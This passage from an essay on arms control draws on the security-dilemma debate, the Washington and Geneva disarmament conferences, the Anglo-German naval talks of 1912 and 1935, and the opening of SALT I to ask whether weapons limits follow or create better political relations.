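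Kydd was right about the direction of the effect. Benign players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 per cent when the stakes were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round after intermediate first-round stakes, but they cooperated much less than his model predicts. Initial distrust also reduced later cooperation. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 per cent of the benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even after intermediate stakes.

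Students playing for a dollar differ greatly from governments with missiles. But the experimenters chose conditions to favour cooperation, and nobody could misread or hide a move. If people fail to recognise a harmless partner under these conditions, a foreign ministry may well do worse.

Kydd's reasoning also complicates Perkovich's proposal to test China's motives by making it an offer. If Beijing accepted limits that would hamper a bid for superiority, Washington would have important evidence that China was not seeking superiority. A refusal would be weaker evidence of China's motives, because a frightened state might also refuse an offer that seemed too risky.

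### Choosing a policy without knowing the motive

Governments have to act before they know which of Jervis's models fits a rival. Glaser separates two questions that these models combine: whether the rival is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than security, and whether it is insecure. In the spiral model the rival is insecure but not greedy, and in the deterrence model it is greedy but secure. Glaser argues that neither model covers a rival that is both greedy and insecure.

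Threats may restrain a state that is both greedy and insecure, but they also make it more insecure. Insecure states are less willing to compromise, more confrontational in a crisis and more inclined to start a preventive war. Glaser notes that a government facing this kind of rival can need the same policy as a government unsure which model applies. In both cases it needs forces strong enough to deter greed, but should avoid, where it can, forces that make the rival fear for its survival.

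Arms control can serve this policy if it restricts missiles able to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos but leaves each country able to retaliate. Such a treaty should calm a frightened rival and still deter an expansionist one. The United States did roughly the opposite when it put multiple warheads on its missiles around 1970. According to Glaser, Soviet leaders saw these weapons as an increased threat, while American supporters of the programme exaggerated Soviet progress on the same technology.

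Gray did not think the United States could safely adopt such a policy. It had promised to defend Western Europe, using nuclear weapons first if necessary, and he argued in 1980 that this promise would be worthless if the nuclear balance were too stable to permit first use. Jervis replied that any war in Europe might escalate out of control, and that this risk would deter Soviet leaders even if neither side could disarm the other.

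Glaser adds that restraint can work without changing any leader's mind, by shifting power inside the rival's government towards people who want better relations. He cites Jack Snyder's 1989 suggestion that talks on conventional forces might help to give civilians a larger role in Soviet defence policy, which the military had dominated. This can work only if the rival has such people and they are close enough to power to benefit.

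### Which model fits the Cold War?

Although Jervis did more than anyone to popularise the security dilemma, he argued in 2001 that the root of the Cold War was a clash between social systems rather than that dilemma. Stalin was almost impossible to reassure, because he thought capitalist states were bound to be hostile and he needed foreign enemies to justify his rule. His successors were less suspicious but did not accept the status quo. In 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told John F. Kennedy that communism would triumph as a matter of historical development, and that trying to stop the spread of ideas would lead to conflict. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was, but they did not think this was possible, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. To Soviet leaders, this looked much like expansion.

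The arms competition was different, at least from the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union could be sure of retaliating. Jervis found that leaders on both sides were driven by "nightmares of inferiority" more than by hopes of gain. His clearest example is the Soviet army in Europe, which was larger than it needed to be and organised to attack, although the archives had shown no serious plan for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe. Western governments assumed the worst, and the United States developed more nuclear weapons in response. Soviet leaders would have been safer with a defensive army, but Leonid Brezhnev did not like to challenge his generals.

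If Jervis is right, limits on weapons could have removed the hostility that the weapons themselves caused, but not the underlying conflict. He concluded that without fundamental change in the Soviet Union, there could be occasional détentes but no end to the Cold War.

Scholars have argued most about the "action–reaction" account of the arms race. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, used the phrase in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, saying that each side's build-up, or even the prospect of one, set off a reaction on the other side whatever their intentions. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this idea by showing that American forecasts of Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s had usually been too low. He also showed that American spending on strategic forces had been falling for years, which is hard to reconcile with a government racing against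 an exaggerated threat.

Wohlstetter's figures are strong evidence against the claim that inflated forecasts drove American programmes. They are weaker evidence against the spiral model, because the Soviet build-up that the forecasters missed may itself have been a reaction to the large American lead of the early 1960s. Even a close match between action and reaction would not have proved McNamara right about motives, because an expansionist state also has to build more when its intended victim does.

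### Why the same record supports both readings

Fear and ambition can produce the same behaviour, as Jervis points out, so it is rarely possible to infer a state's motives from its actions. If it were, states in a security dilemma would have recognised their situation and tried to escape it.

Whether a conflict looks like a spiral can also depend on how far a historian traces the motives behind it. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 looks like one if Khrushchev sent missiles to protect Cuba and offset American superiority. Jervis cites later research suggesting that he wanted them partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, an offensive motive. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, both defensive aims. A historian could defend stopping at any of these explanations.

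Restraint is just as ambiguous. Stalin passed up some chances to expand, most obviously in Greece, which might suggest that his aims were limited. But he held back mainly where he expected strong Western opposition, as the deterrence model predicts. In 1950 he approved North Korea's invasion of the South, and Western leaders took this as proof that he would run great risks to expand. He now seems to have approved it only because he was convinced that the United States would not fight.

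It would help most to know how the rival would have responded to a policy that nobody tried. The archives can provide only indirect evidence of that, and even an admission of error may not settle the question. In 1957 Khrushchev told his colleagues in private that Soviet pressure on Turkey and Iran after the war had driven both countries towards the West, and he called it "literally a stupidity". He had described a spiral, but he never said whether the Soviet Union should have wanted less from its neighbours or only pursued it more tactfully.

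## Did interwar disarmament fail because of politics?

Between 1921 and 1936 the great powers held several conferences on limiting their weapons. They limited battleships for more than a decade but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Many people at the time blamed politics, arguing that governments would not disarm while the quarrels that had led them to arm continued. There was also a practical obstacle, since a government could count a rival's battleships from abroad but not its trained reservists. The conferences at Washington in 1921–22 and Geneva in 1932–34 help show how much each obstacle mattered.

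### Armaments as a symptom

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish writer who ran the disarmament section of the League of Nations for its first six years, came to think that disarmament was the wrong place to start. In his memoirs, which VQR reviewed, he wrote that nations "are armed because they mistrust each other", not the other way round. He argued that a question governments neglect becomes a problem, then a dispute, then a conflict and finally a war. He thought that wanting disarmament before the parties agreed on some fundamentals was "as absurd as to want people to go undressed in winter".

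Madariaga already held this view in the 1920s. The Spectator's *A Peace Symposium* (1929) describes a lecture in which he said that "the problem of disarmament is not the problem of disarmament". In the reviewer's summary, armaments were symptoms of a disorder in the body politic. Madariaga also said that "all disarmament conferences are armament conferences". The reviewer explained that governments would sometimes cut their forces but would not accept a worse position relative to anyone else. Italy offered to reduce its arms to any level, provided that no country in Europe had more.

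TIME's *The Bear's Plan* records a fable that Madariaga told at Geneva in 1932, after the Soviet delegate proposed total disarmament. At the animals' disarmament conference, the lion looked at the eagle and proposed abolishing talons, and the tiger looked at the elephant and proposed abolishing tusks. Finally, the bear proposed abolishing everything except "the great universal embrace".

Hans Morgenthau took much the same view after the Second World War. In a lecture that The Harvard Crimson reported, he called disarmament conferences "a kind of ritual" in which delegates do not directly discuss the political problems that shape the negotiations. He did not think inspection would solve this, and said that to want effective inspection was "to desire a utopia or not to want disarmament". Even the German pacifist Ludwig Quidde, in his Nobel lecture of 1927, had called it naive to think that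 disarmament had to come before security, because lightly armed nations can go to war just as easily as heavily armed ones.

Philip Noel-Baker, the British assistant to the president of the Geneva conference, thought the conference could have succeeded. In his 1979 history of it, cited in Davies (2004), *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, he argued that there was a real opportunity in the summer of 1932 and blamed the British foreign secretary for wasting it. Noel-Baker also took security into account. In a speech in Manchester in early 1934, reported in Papers Past's *League Will Fail*, he stressed sanctions under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, the clause on resisting aggressors. But he thought governments could have chosen differently, whereas Madariaga thought they had started with the wrong question.

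### How three rivals limited their battleships

By 1921 the three largest naval powers were entering an expensive arms race. The United States was building seven battleships and six battle cruisers. Japan had just launched the world's largest battleship and planned a front line of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain, which owed American lenders a great deal of money, did not want to fall to third place.

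A political conflict lay behind the race, at least in the Pacific. In Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), John H. Maurer (not the John Maurer cited earlier on competitive negotiation) describes American plans to send the battle fleet across the Pacific to defeat Japan, and Japanese plans to defeat that fleet when it came. Britain and the United States had less to fight about, but President Woodrow Wilson's adviser Edward House still warned the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, that a naval race would put the two countries in the position Britain and Germany had been in before the war.

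The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the admirals present when he opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap ships if the others did the same. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), he offered to give up 30 American ships (846,000 tons), half of them still under construction, if Britain gave up 23 (583,000 tons) and Japan gave up 25 (449,000 tons), some of which existed only on paper.

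The Five-Power Treaty of February 1922 followed his proposal fairly closely. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers, to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons. With a few exceptions, the parties also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years.

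Japan's admirals had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. They reckoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about 50 per cent larger than the defending fleet. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be only 43 per cent larger than theirs, which they thought they could defeat, but at 60 per cent it would be 67 per cent larger. Another clause in the treaty made 60 per cent tolerable. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) notes that it forbade the parties to expand their fortifications on certain Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet sailing west would therefore have no strong base near Japan for refuelling and repairs.

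The powers also negotiated a political settlement, which had three parts:

- Britain and Japan ended the alliance they had formed in 1902.
- In its place, the Four-Power Treaty committed Britain, Japan, the United States and France to respect each other's Pacific islands and to consult in a crisis.
- The Nine-Power Treaty committed all the governments at the conference to respect China's territorial integrity and to keep its trade open to everyone.

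### Did the political settlement make the limits possible?

The end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance probably made the 5:5:3 naval ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan acceptable to the Americans. While the alliance lasted, an American planner who had to allow for a war against both allies would have seen the ratio as eight to five against him. Once it ended, the same ratio gave the United States equality with Britain and a comfortable lead over Japan.

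The rest of the settlement is harder to describe as a precondition for the limits, because the diplomats worked on both at once. Hughes made his offer before any of the political treaties existed. The four powers signed their treaty in December, a month after his speech, and Japan accepted the ratio within days. The political treaties also resolved little. The Four-Power Treaty promised consultation, and the Nine-Power Treaty had no means of enforcement. American and Japanese officers kept planning for war with each other, although relations between the two countries had reached a détente. The naval treaty still passes the test of a meaningful limit proposed earlier, because it scrapped ships that governments had already paid to start. Governments could therefore agree to real limits without rapprochement, though they may have needed the détente.

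Costlow, by contrast, argues that arms control typically ratifies decisions that states have already made and does not itself cause the reductions. His publisher is the institute that Colin Gray co-founded. Gray quipped about the years from the 1920s to the 1990s, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be ...", a line Keith Payne repeats in his foreword to Dodge's study. Bruce Berkowitz, whom Maurer quotes, went further and suggested that the Washington treaty may have been "irrelevant", since voters would not have paid for the battleships anyway.

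Maurer's reply to Berkowitz is persuasive, because Britain had already tried restraint without a treaty. At the end of the war it cancelled three battle cruisers, hoping the United States would slow down too. The American programme continued. President-elect Warren Harding called for "a big navy" in December 1920, and that winter Lloyd George's cabinet reluctantly concluded that Britain would have to build as well. Congress might eventually have cut off the money for the American ships, but each government was more likely to stop building if it knew the other two would, and the treaty gave them that assurance.

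*Sunken Treaties* (Goldman 1994) uses the interwar naval conferences to challenge assumptions that arms control theorists had drawn from the Cold War. Goldman distinguishes a strategy that combines limits on forces with efforts to resolve political conflict from one confined to technical limits. The Washington Conference was plainly an attempt at the first. If she is right that arms control can be "a constructive tool for restructuring power relationships", it makes little sense to ask whether the ratio or the settlement came first, because Hughes used each to obtain the other. Japan would have found the 60 per cent ratio much harder to accept without the ban on new bases, which was both an arms limit and a promise not to threaten Japan at home.

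Madariaga was less impressed. In a passage that The Spectator (1929) quoted, he asked whether the Washington conference had been as rich in "true international wealth" as in "five national savings". But Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin count making it cheaper to prepare for war among the aims of arms control.

### How the naval limits ended

Later conferences had less success. In 1927 Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva but failed to agree on limits for cruisers, the smaller warships that the Washington treaty had left largely unregulated. The dispute was between Britain and the United States, the two friendliest parties. Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's volume, links the slow progress after 1922 partly to the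 greater say that governments gave their naval officers.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan. It caused a furious row in Japan, where many naval officers thought the civilian government had overruled them on a matter of national survival. In September 1931 Japanese troops seized Manchuria from China. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of a second London conference after the other powers refused it naval equality. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

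The timing fits the political explanation well. Japan's aims changed between 1922 and 1934, while the terms stayed the same and battleships became no harder to count. David Armstrong, writing in Goldstein and Maurer's volume, traces the trouble to China, which the Washington powers had treated as a secondary matter. He suggests that if China had been unified in the 1920s, with a growing economy and trade with a liberal Japan, Japan's soldiers might have had a weaker case for taking what they wanted by force. He admits that the Depression might still have led to war. May also stresses the Depression, because the whole order of the 1920s depended on the American economy. On that account, the Depression was a third factor that wrecked both the naval limits and the political settlement.

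Even so, the limits lasted for five years after the invasion of Manchuria. An agreement that was only a symptom of good relations should have ended sooner. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a site on warship history, Japan cheated extensively, but the treaty still stopped the arms race and cut spending. It also says the ratio allowed Japan a larger share of tonnage than its economy could have won in open competition, which gave Japan a reason to comply as long as it was not preparing for a major war.

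Critics have long blamed the treaties for British and American weakness in the late 1930s, and the introduction to Goldstein and Maurer's volume repeats the charge. But for years Congress did not fund all the ships that the treaties permitted. Hedley Bull made a stronger criticism when he pointed out that limits on big-gun ships encouraged navies to work on aircraft carriers and submarines. The powers had stopped a race in the weapon they understood best, but by 1941 big-gun ships were no longer the most important weapon at sea.

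### Equality and security at Geneva

The Geneva conference had a harder task. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted the German army to 100,000 men and forbidden it tanks, heavy guns and aircraft. Germany demanded equality, which meant that either its neighbours had to disarm or it could rearm. France, which German armies had invaded twice since 1870, demanded security first. In 1919 France had given up its plan to occupy the Rhineland permanently in return for a British and American promise to help it against a German attack. The US Senate rejected the arrangement, and Britain then withdrew its promise too.

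Before the conference opened in February 1932, France announced that its forces were already at the lowest level consistent with its security. Its first proposal was an international force under the League. Louis Aubert, who helped draft the plan, admitted privately that its central idea was "unreal" and useful only as a tactic to win over public opinion.

In April the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, made a moderate offer. Germany would double its army to 200,000 men and continue to do without "offensive" weapons if everyone else gave them up. The British and American leaders thought this could be the basis of a settlement. The French prime minister, André Tardieu, sent word that he had laryngitis and could not come to discuss it. A month later President Hindenburg dismissed Brüning, and some British writers blamed Tardieu for making it easier for Hitler to come to power.

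Noel-Baker saw another opportunity in June, when President Herbert Hoover proposed to cut world arms spending by a third and to abolish bombers, tanks, heavy guns, and chemical and biological weapons. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union agreed. France objected that the plan did not mention security, and on 7 July the British foreign secretary, John Simon, rejected nearly all of it. Noel-Baker wrote that Simon had "killed the Hoover Plan", and Davies agrees that British hostility did more damage than French objections did.

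This shows that Britain mattered, but not that the plan would have worked without Simon. Germany had few of the weapons that Hoover wanted to abolish, so it would have given up little by accepting. The plan also exempted the troops each country needed for policing at home, which spared the small American army and put most of the burden on France. Rather like the animals in Madariaga's fable, the plan's enthusiasts were supporting cuts that would fall mostly on others.

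Germany walked out that July and returned only after Britain, France and the United States agreed in December to recognise its equality "in a system which would provide security for all nations". The conference resumed on 31 January 1933, the day after Hitler became chancellor. In March the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, presented a complete draft treaty that would have given France and Germany armies of 200,000 men each and allowed Germany equality within five years. France accepted the main terms on condition that inspectors first test the system of supervision for four years. Britain and the United States agreed to this in September. On 14 October Germany left the conference for good. A week later it announced that it was leaving the League as well, according to EBSCO's *Geneva Disarmament Conference*.

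Davies shows that France gave up more than any other great power at the conference, although traditional accounts blame it for the failure. It dropped its demand for British and American guarantees, accepted German equality in principle and agreed to start destroying its heavy weapons after a trial period. He concedes that these concessions may have come too late, since after Brüning fell no German government was likely to accept a treaty that delayed its rearmament. The most that anyone can safely claim for Noel-Baker's view is that there may have been a chance in the spring of 1932, before Hoover's plan. Even then, French intelligence knew that Germany was secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union.

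### Could inspections explain the difference?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a different explanation for why the powers limited battleships and not armies. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could report it in good time, and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts" about numbers of ships and sizes of guns. It admitted it might miss small excesses in tonnage but expected to notice large ones.

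Limits on armies and air forces were hard to check without inspectors, because a country with conscription could recall a large pool of trained men in weeks, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Britain did not want inspectors. The Admiralty warned that its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack. At a cabinet committee in June 1933, a participant argued that rigorous inspection would reveal "the nakedness of the land" and show France that the promise was worthless. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

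These documents are valuable because their writers had no reason to posture for the public. They also show that Britain was partly hiding its weakness from France, a friendly country, to preserve a guarantee it could not honour. The objection to inspectors was therefore as much political as military.

Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits the contrast between ships and armies, and even the 1935 agreement in which Britain let Hitler build a fleet 35 per cent as large as its own. But the contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rivals also differed. The main naval competitors in 1922 were Britain, Japan and the United States, while the main land powers at Geneva were France and Germany, which had much more reason to fear each other.

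| Case | Could rivals count the weapons from outside? | Relations between the main parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes | Wary but improving | Limits |
| Submarines, 1922 | Mostly | Britain and France friendly | No limits |
| Cruisers, 1927 | Yes | Britain and the United States friendly | No limits |
| Armies and aircraft, 1932–34 | No | France and Germany hostile | No limits |
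| Battleships, 1934–36 | Yes | Japan and the United States hostile | Japan withdrew |

Being able to count weapons was not enough to secure agreement. In 1921 the Admiralty expected to learn before long of any new submarine or battleship, yet the Washington powers could not agree on submarines because France refused a low limit. Britain and the United States also failed to agree on cruisers in 1927, despite their friendly relations. James Fearon's point about bargaining explains that failure better than hostility or secrecy does, since each side wanted a treaty that suited its own kind of cruiser. Coe and Vaynman accept, in a note, that political change in Germany and Japan ended the naval treaties.

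Coe and Vaynman's explanation and Madariaga's both fit Geneva, and the table cannot show which is right, because France and Germany were hostile and their forces were also hard to count. The last year of the talks is more revealing. Coe and Vaynman write that British resistance to inspection defeated the attempts at general disarmament, but in September 1933 Britain accepted the supervised trial that France wanted. Britain may have done so without much conviction, since Foreign Office officials had called MacDonald's plan "simply a demonstration for internal consumption", but it was Germany that left the talks.

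Hitler then offered to let an international commission monitor German rearmament, on terms that would allow Germany an army of 300,000 men and an air force half the size of France's. In April 1934 the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, ended the negotiations, citing the increase in Germany's military budget. Inspectors could have counted Germany's guns, but that would not have met Barthou's objection to Germany's plans to acquire many more.

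## What do the Anglo-German naval talks of 1912 to 1935 show?

Britain and Germany twice tried to agree on the size of the German navy. The 1912 talks failed shortly before relations between the two countries improved. They signed an agreement in June 1935, when Hitler was openly breaking the Treaty of Versailles and relations were about to get much worse. Battleships were easy to count from abroad both times, so the difficulty of checking compliance cannot explain why only the 1935 talks succeeded.

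### The Haldane mission

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy secretary, wanted a fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) describes this fleet as a means of coercing Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power. Britain responded by building ships faster, and by 1912 the cost worried ministers in both countries.

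In January 1912 a London banker, Ernest Cassel, carried a memorandum to Berlin in which Britain asked Germany not to enlarge its naval programme and, if possible, to slow it down. In return, Britain would help Germany acquire colonies, and each country would promise not to join an aggressive combination against the other. Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, arrived on 8 February to explore the offer.

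Tirpitz had already prepared a new naval law, the Novelle, which added three battleships and kept more of the fleet ready for action. He would offer Haldane no more than a one-year delay in starting the first extra ship. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, would give up more, but only if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war.

The two governments spent March exchanging draft pledges. The German draft said that if either country became entangled in a war in which it was not the aggressor, the other would observe "at least benevolent neutrality". On 14 March the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, offered a promise to "make no unprovoked attack upon Germany and pursue no aggressive policy toward her". The German ambassador asked him to add that Britain would remain neutral if war were "forced upon Germany", but Grey refused.

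His difficulty was with the alliances. If Austria went to war with Russia, Germany would support Austria, France would have to support Russia, and Germany could say that its enemies had forced the war on it. Britain's promise of neutrality would then oblige it to stand aside while Germany defeated France. Bethmann Hollweg replied that without a guarantee of neutrality the naval law would go ahead, and it did. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told Grey that Germany wanted "a promise we cannot give" and was offering nothing solid in return.

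### Which should come first?

The British and German governments disagreed about whether arms control follows better relations. John H. Maurer (2014) quotes German diplomats telling the British that once there was a "thoroughly good and healthy atmosphere", both countries would see that the naval race was absurd. Winston Churchill, who took charge of the Royal Navy in October 1911, had told the German ambassador that however hard people worked for trust, they would make little headway while the German navy kept growing.

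Each side's theory served its own interests. A political understanding on German terms would have separated Britain from France and Russia, and a naval agreement on British terms would have preserved Britain's superiority at a lower cost. Bönker concludes that the talks "never stood a chance" because neither side would accept an agreement that left it worse off, which is what Gray would have expected.

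But the two countries had few direct disputes. Churchill said in 1908 that they had "no prize to fight for" and "no place to fight in". The obstacle was what Germany might do to France, and a colonial settlement could not remove it. If rapprochement had to come first, it would have required a settlement among all the great powers, which Haldane could not have arranged in Berlin.

The German government was also divided. According to Maurer, Bethmann Hollweg saw battleships as bargaining chips, while Tirpitz saw them as Germany's protection against a hostile Britain. The treasury secretary resigned in 1912 rather than accept the increase. Kaiser Wilhelm II sided with Tirpitz.

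### Churchill's naval holiday

On 18 March 1912, four days after Grey offered his formula, Churchill warned in the House of Commons that Britain would build two capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He then proposed a "holiday" that required no such formula. If Germany did not start the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would not start its five. He repeated the offer in March and October 1913, with two German ships against four British ones, and estimated that this would save Germany £6 million and Britain £12 million over three years.

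Germany stood to gain from a holiday even in relative terms, because it would leave Britain's lead unchanged. If both countries built as planned, that lead would grow by two ships each time. The Kaiser nevertheless replied that such an arrangement "would only be possible between allies", which is an example of Gray's paradox. In February 1914 he complained to Bethmann Hollweg that England was disputing "my right to decide on the sea power required by Germany". Tirpitz worried that a pause might put shipyard workers out of a job and encourage his opponents in the German parliament, the Reichstag, where the Social Democrats had become the largest party.

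Historians disagree about whether Churchill was sincere in proposing a naval holiday. Bönker writes that talk of naval holidays after 1912 "served a strictly propagandistic purpose". Maurer thinks Churchill was sincere and cites the German ambassador, who reported the same. A letter Churchill wrote in May 1914 supports both views. He hoped to accompany a British squadron to the regatta at Kiel and raise the holiday again there. He also wanted to discuss limits on the size of ships, fewer ships in home waters and mutual inspections to reduce spying. He admitted that he expected no agreement on these points, but he wanted the idea clearly understood in case it ever became possible. He also reminded his colleagues how strongly people felt about naval spending, and a German refusal would help him defend his budget. Grey and Asquith stopped him from going.

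### A détente without a treaty

Relations improved anyway. When war broke out in the Balkans in the autumn of 1912, Britain and Germany worked together at a conference in London to contain it. In August 1913 they agreed on their spheres of interest in Portugal's African colonies, and in June 1914 they reached terms on the railway Germany was building to Baghdad.

The naval race eased as well. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that for the next few years he had no objection to a ratio of ten German to sixteen British ships in the battle fleets, The Spectator reported. Churchill said in March that the two governments practically agreed on proportions, which The Spectator summarised as "not on a bargain, but on an independent coincidence of opinion". Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, treats this as arms control without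 a treaty. Churchill followed a version of tit-for-tat, matching German building and offering to match German restraint, and leaders in both countries concluded that restraint was worthwhile. Yet the informal understanding did not significantly improve relations.

Restraint over battleships also allowed other kinds of competition. In Hansard's *Mr Churchill's Statement*, from 1913, Churchill said the navy was costing more than two years earlier, despite having less work in hand on capital ships, partly because Britain was keeping more ships in full commission in response to the new German law.

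It is doubtful that the ratio restrained either country much. Britain entered the war with 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany with 26, so Germany had already lost the race. Germany also needed money for its army, which it enlarged in 1913. Otte (2013), in *Détente 1914*, argues that Britain's relations with Germany depended on its relations with Russia, and that the recovery of Russian power after 1912 explains why officials in London and Berlin were seeking friendlier terms. If so, a third factor, Russia's recovery, gave Germany a reason to spend on soldiers instead of ships and gave both governments a reason to improve relations.

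In Bönker's view, the naval race did not cause the decision to go to war in August 1914, though it had left Britain and Germany suspicious and hostile. Sean Lynn-Jones argued in *Détente and Deterrence* (1986) that the détente helped to bring on the war. Because the two governments had cooperated over the Balkans, German leaders could hope that Britain would stay out, and British leaders could hope that Germany would restrain Austria. Grey was slow to issue a clear warning, partly because he did not want to spoil the cooperation.

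This outcome fits Gray's argument, because he would not expect an easing of tension to last while the underlying conflict remained. It counts against advising negotiators to wait for a détente. Britain and Germany had one for about two years without coming near a naval treaty, and it collapsed within six weeks of the assassination at Sarajevo. Détente was not enough to produce an agreement, but the case can't show whether it was necessary or would have been enough with more time. Otte found that Grey's private secretary, William Tyrrell, was planning a secret mission to Germany for the summer of 1914.

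### Why Britain signed with Hitler

Hitler thought the Kaiser had been foolish to make an enemy of Britain by building a fleet. He wanted British friendship, or at least indifference, while he expanded to the east. Bethmann Hollweg had asked for British neutrality before he would limit the navy, whereas Hitler offered the limit first and hoped friendship would follow.

In May 1935 Hitler proposed a fleet 35 per cent as large as Britain's. His envoy, Joachim von Ribbentrop, opened the talks in London on 4 June by insisting that Britain accept this figure before discussing anything else. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, protested that this was no way to begin a negotiation and walked out. The cabinet accepted the demand almost at once, and the two governments exchanged notes on 18 June.

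The notes fixed the German fleet permanently at 35 per cent of British tonnage. The rule was looser for submarines, which Versailles had forbidden Germany to have. Germany could build up to Britain's level, provided it stayed within the overall total, but it promised to stop at 45 per cent unless it decided that circumstances required more. In that case, it would give notice and hold a "friendly discussion".

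British ministers had seen France reject Hitler's offer to limit the German army in 1934. The following March he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, or about 550,000 men, nearly twice the limit he had offered. In April Germany told Britain it was building twelve submarines. Britain could not prevent any of this without threatening war, so the realistic alternative to a German fleet limited to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's was no limit.

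The Admiralty had other reasons to want a ceiling on the German fleet, none of which required trusting Hitler. Japan was leaving the Washington treaty, and a known ceiling would make it safer to send British ships to the Far East. Joseph Maiolo adds, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany* (1998), that the Admiralty wanted Germany to build a conventional fleet because that was the kind Britain knew how to defeat.

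The agreement hurt Britain politically. In April 1935 Britain, France and Italy jointly condemned German rearmament at Stresa. Two months later Britain approved a German fleet well above the Versailles limits, over French objections. For battleships, 35 per cent of Britain's allowance under the Washington treaty was 183,750 tons, slightly more than France's allowance. Churchill, by then out of office, complained that Britain had condoned German treaty-breaking and shaken the Stresa front. He was right that Britain had condoned treaty-breaking, but the front was already in trouble because Mussolini was preparing to invade Ethiopia. His invasion in October destroyed what remained of it.

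### Did the limit ever restrain German building?

For most of the time it was in force, the 35 per cent limit probably did not keep Germany from building ships it would otherwise have built. German shipyards had built few large warships since 1919, and the army and air force competed with the navy for steel. When war began in September 1939, Germany had two battleships and three smaller "pocket battleships", while Britain had fifteen capital ships. Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, wrote that his surface fleet could do little more than show that it knew how to die gallantly.

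Kydd's reasoning about costly signals implies that Hitler's offer should have reassured nobody, because he gave up only ships he could not have built for years.

The limit would not have constrained Germany until the 1940s, and Hitler abandoned it before then. In December 1938 Germany gave notice that it would build submarines up to the British level. British naval officers went to Berlin for friendly talks but did not change the decision. In January 1939 Hitler approved Plan Z, a building programme that included ten battleships and would have taken Germany far past 35 per cent. On 28 April he denounced the agreement in a speech to the Reichstag, blaming Britain's guarantee to Poland. The agreement had survived his march into the Rhineland and his annexation of Austria, but that is weak evidence of its strength because it required Germany to give up so little.

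Germany also cheated on the size of its ships. It declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, the maximum under a further agreement of 1937, when the true figure was nearly 42,000. The Admiralty could easily count German battleships but could not measure their tonnage, and it believed the declared figure, although in 1932 it had been confident that it would notice large excesses.

The failure of 1912 fits Gray's argument better than the agreement of 1935 does, although the conflict was more over France than between the negotiators. The 1935 agreement refutes only the claim that hostile states will not sign. It did little to make war less likely or less destructive, and Germany saved little by keeping to a ceiling it could not reach. Britain gained a figure for German naval strength to plan around for a few years, which was useful while it was also worried about Japan, and an early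 warning when Hitler invoked the submarine clause. In exchange, it gave up a legal ban it was not prepared to enforce and lost some of France's confidence, which it would need in 1939. The bargain was not absurd for a country with three possible enemies, but the agreement was worth far less than it seemed in June 1935.

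## Did SALT I create détente or depend on it?

On 26 May 1972, in Moscow, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty covered defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Together they make up SALT I. They are a harder test than the naval agreement of 1935, because both countries could have built many more weapons and because American forces were then fighting a North Vietnamese army that Moscow had helped to arm. Most histories treat SALT I as the centrepiece of détente, but that doesn't settle whether the agreements eased tension or tension had to ease before the two countries could sign them.

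### What the agreements limited

The ABM Treaty had no end date. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. It banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In a letter submitting the agreements to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) noted that the United States would have to give up a site in Montana where construction had started. The Soviet Union could keep the system it already had around Moscow. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one area each.

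The Interim Agreement stopped both countries from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction. At sea, the United States could have up to 710 missile tubes on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. But the United States could go above 656 tubes, and the Soviet Union above 740, only by retiring an older launcher for each new one. In total, the Soviet Union could therefore have about 2,358 launchers on land and at sea, and the United States 1,710.

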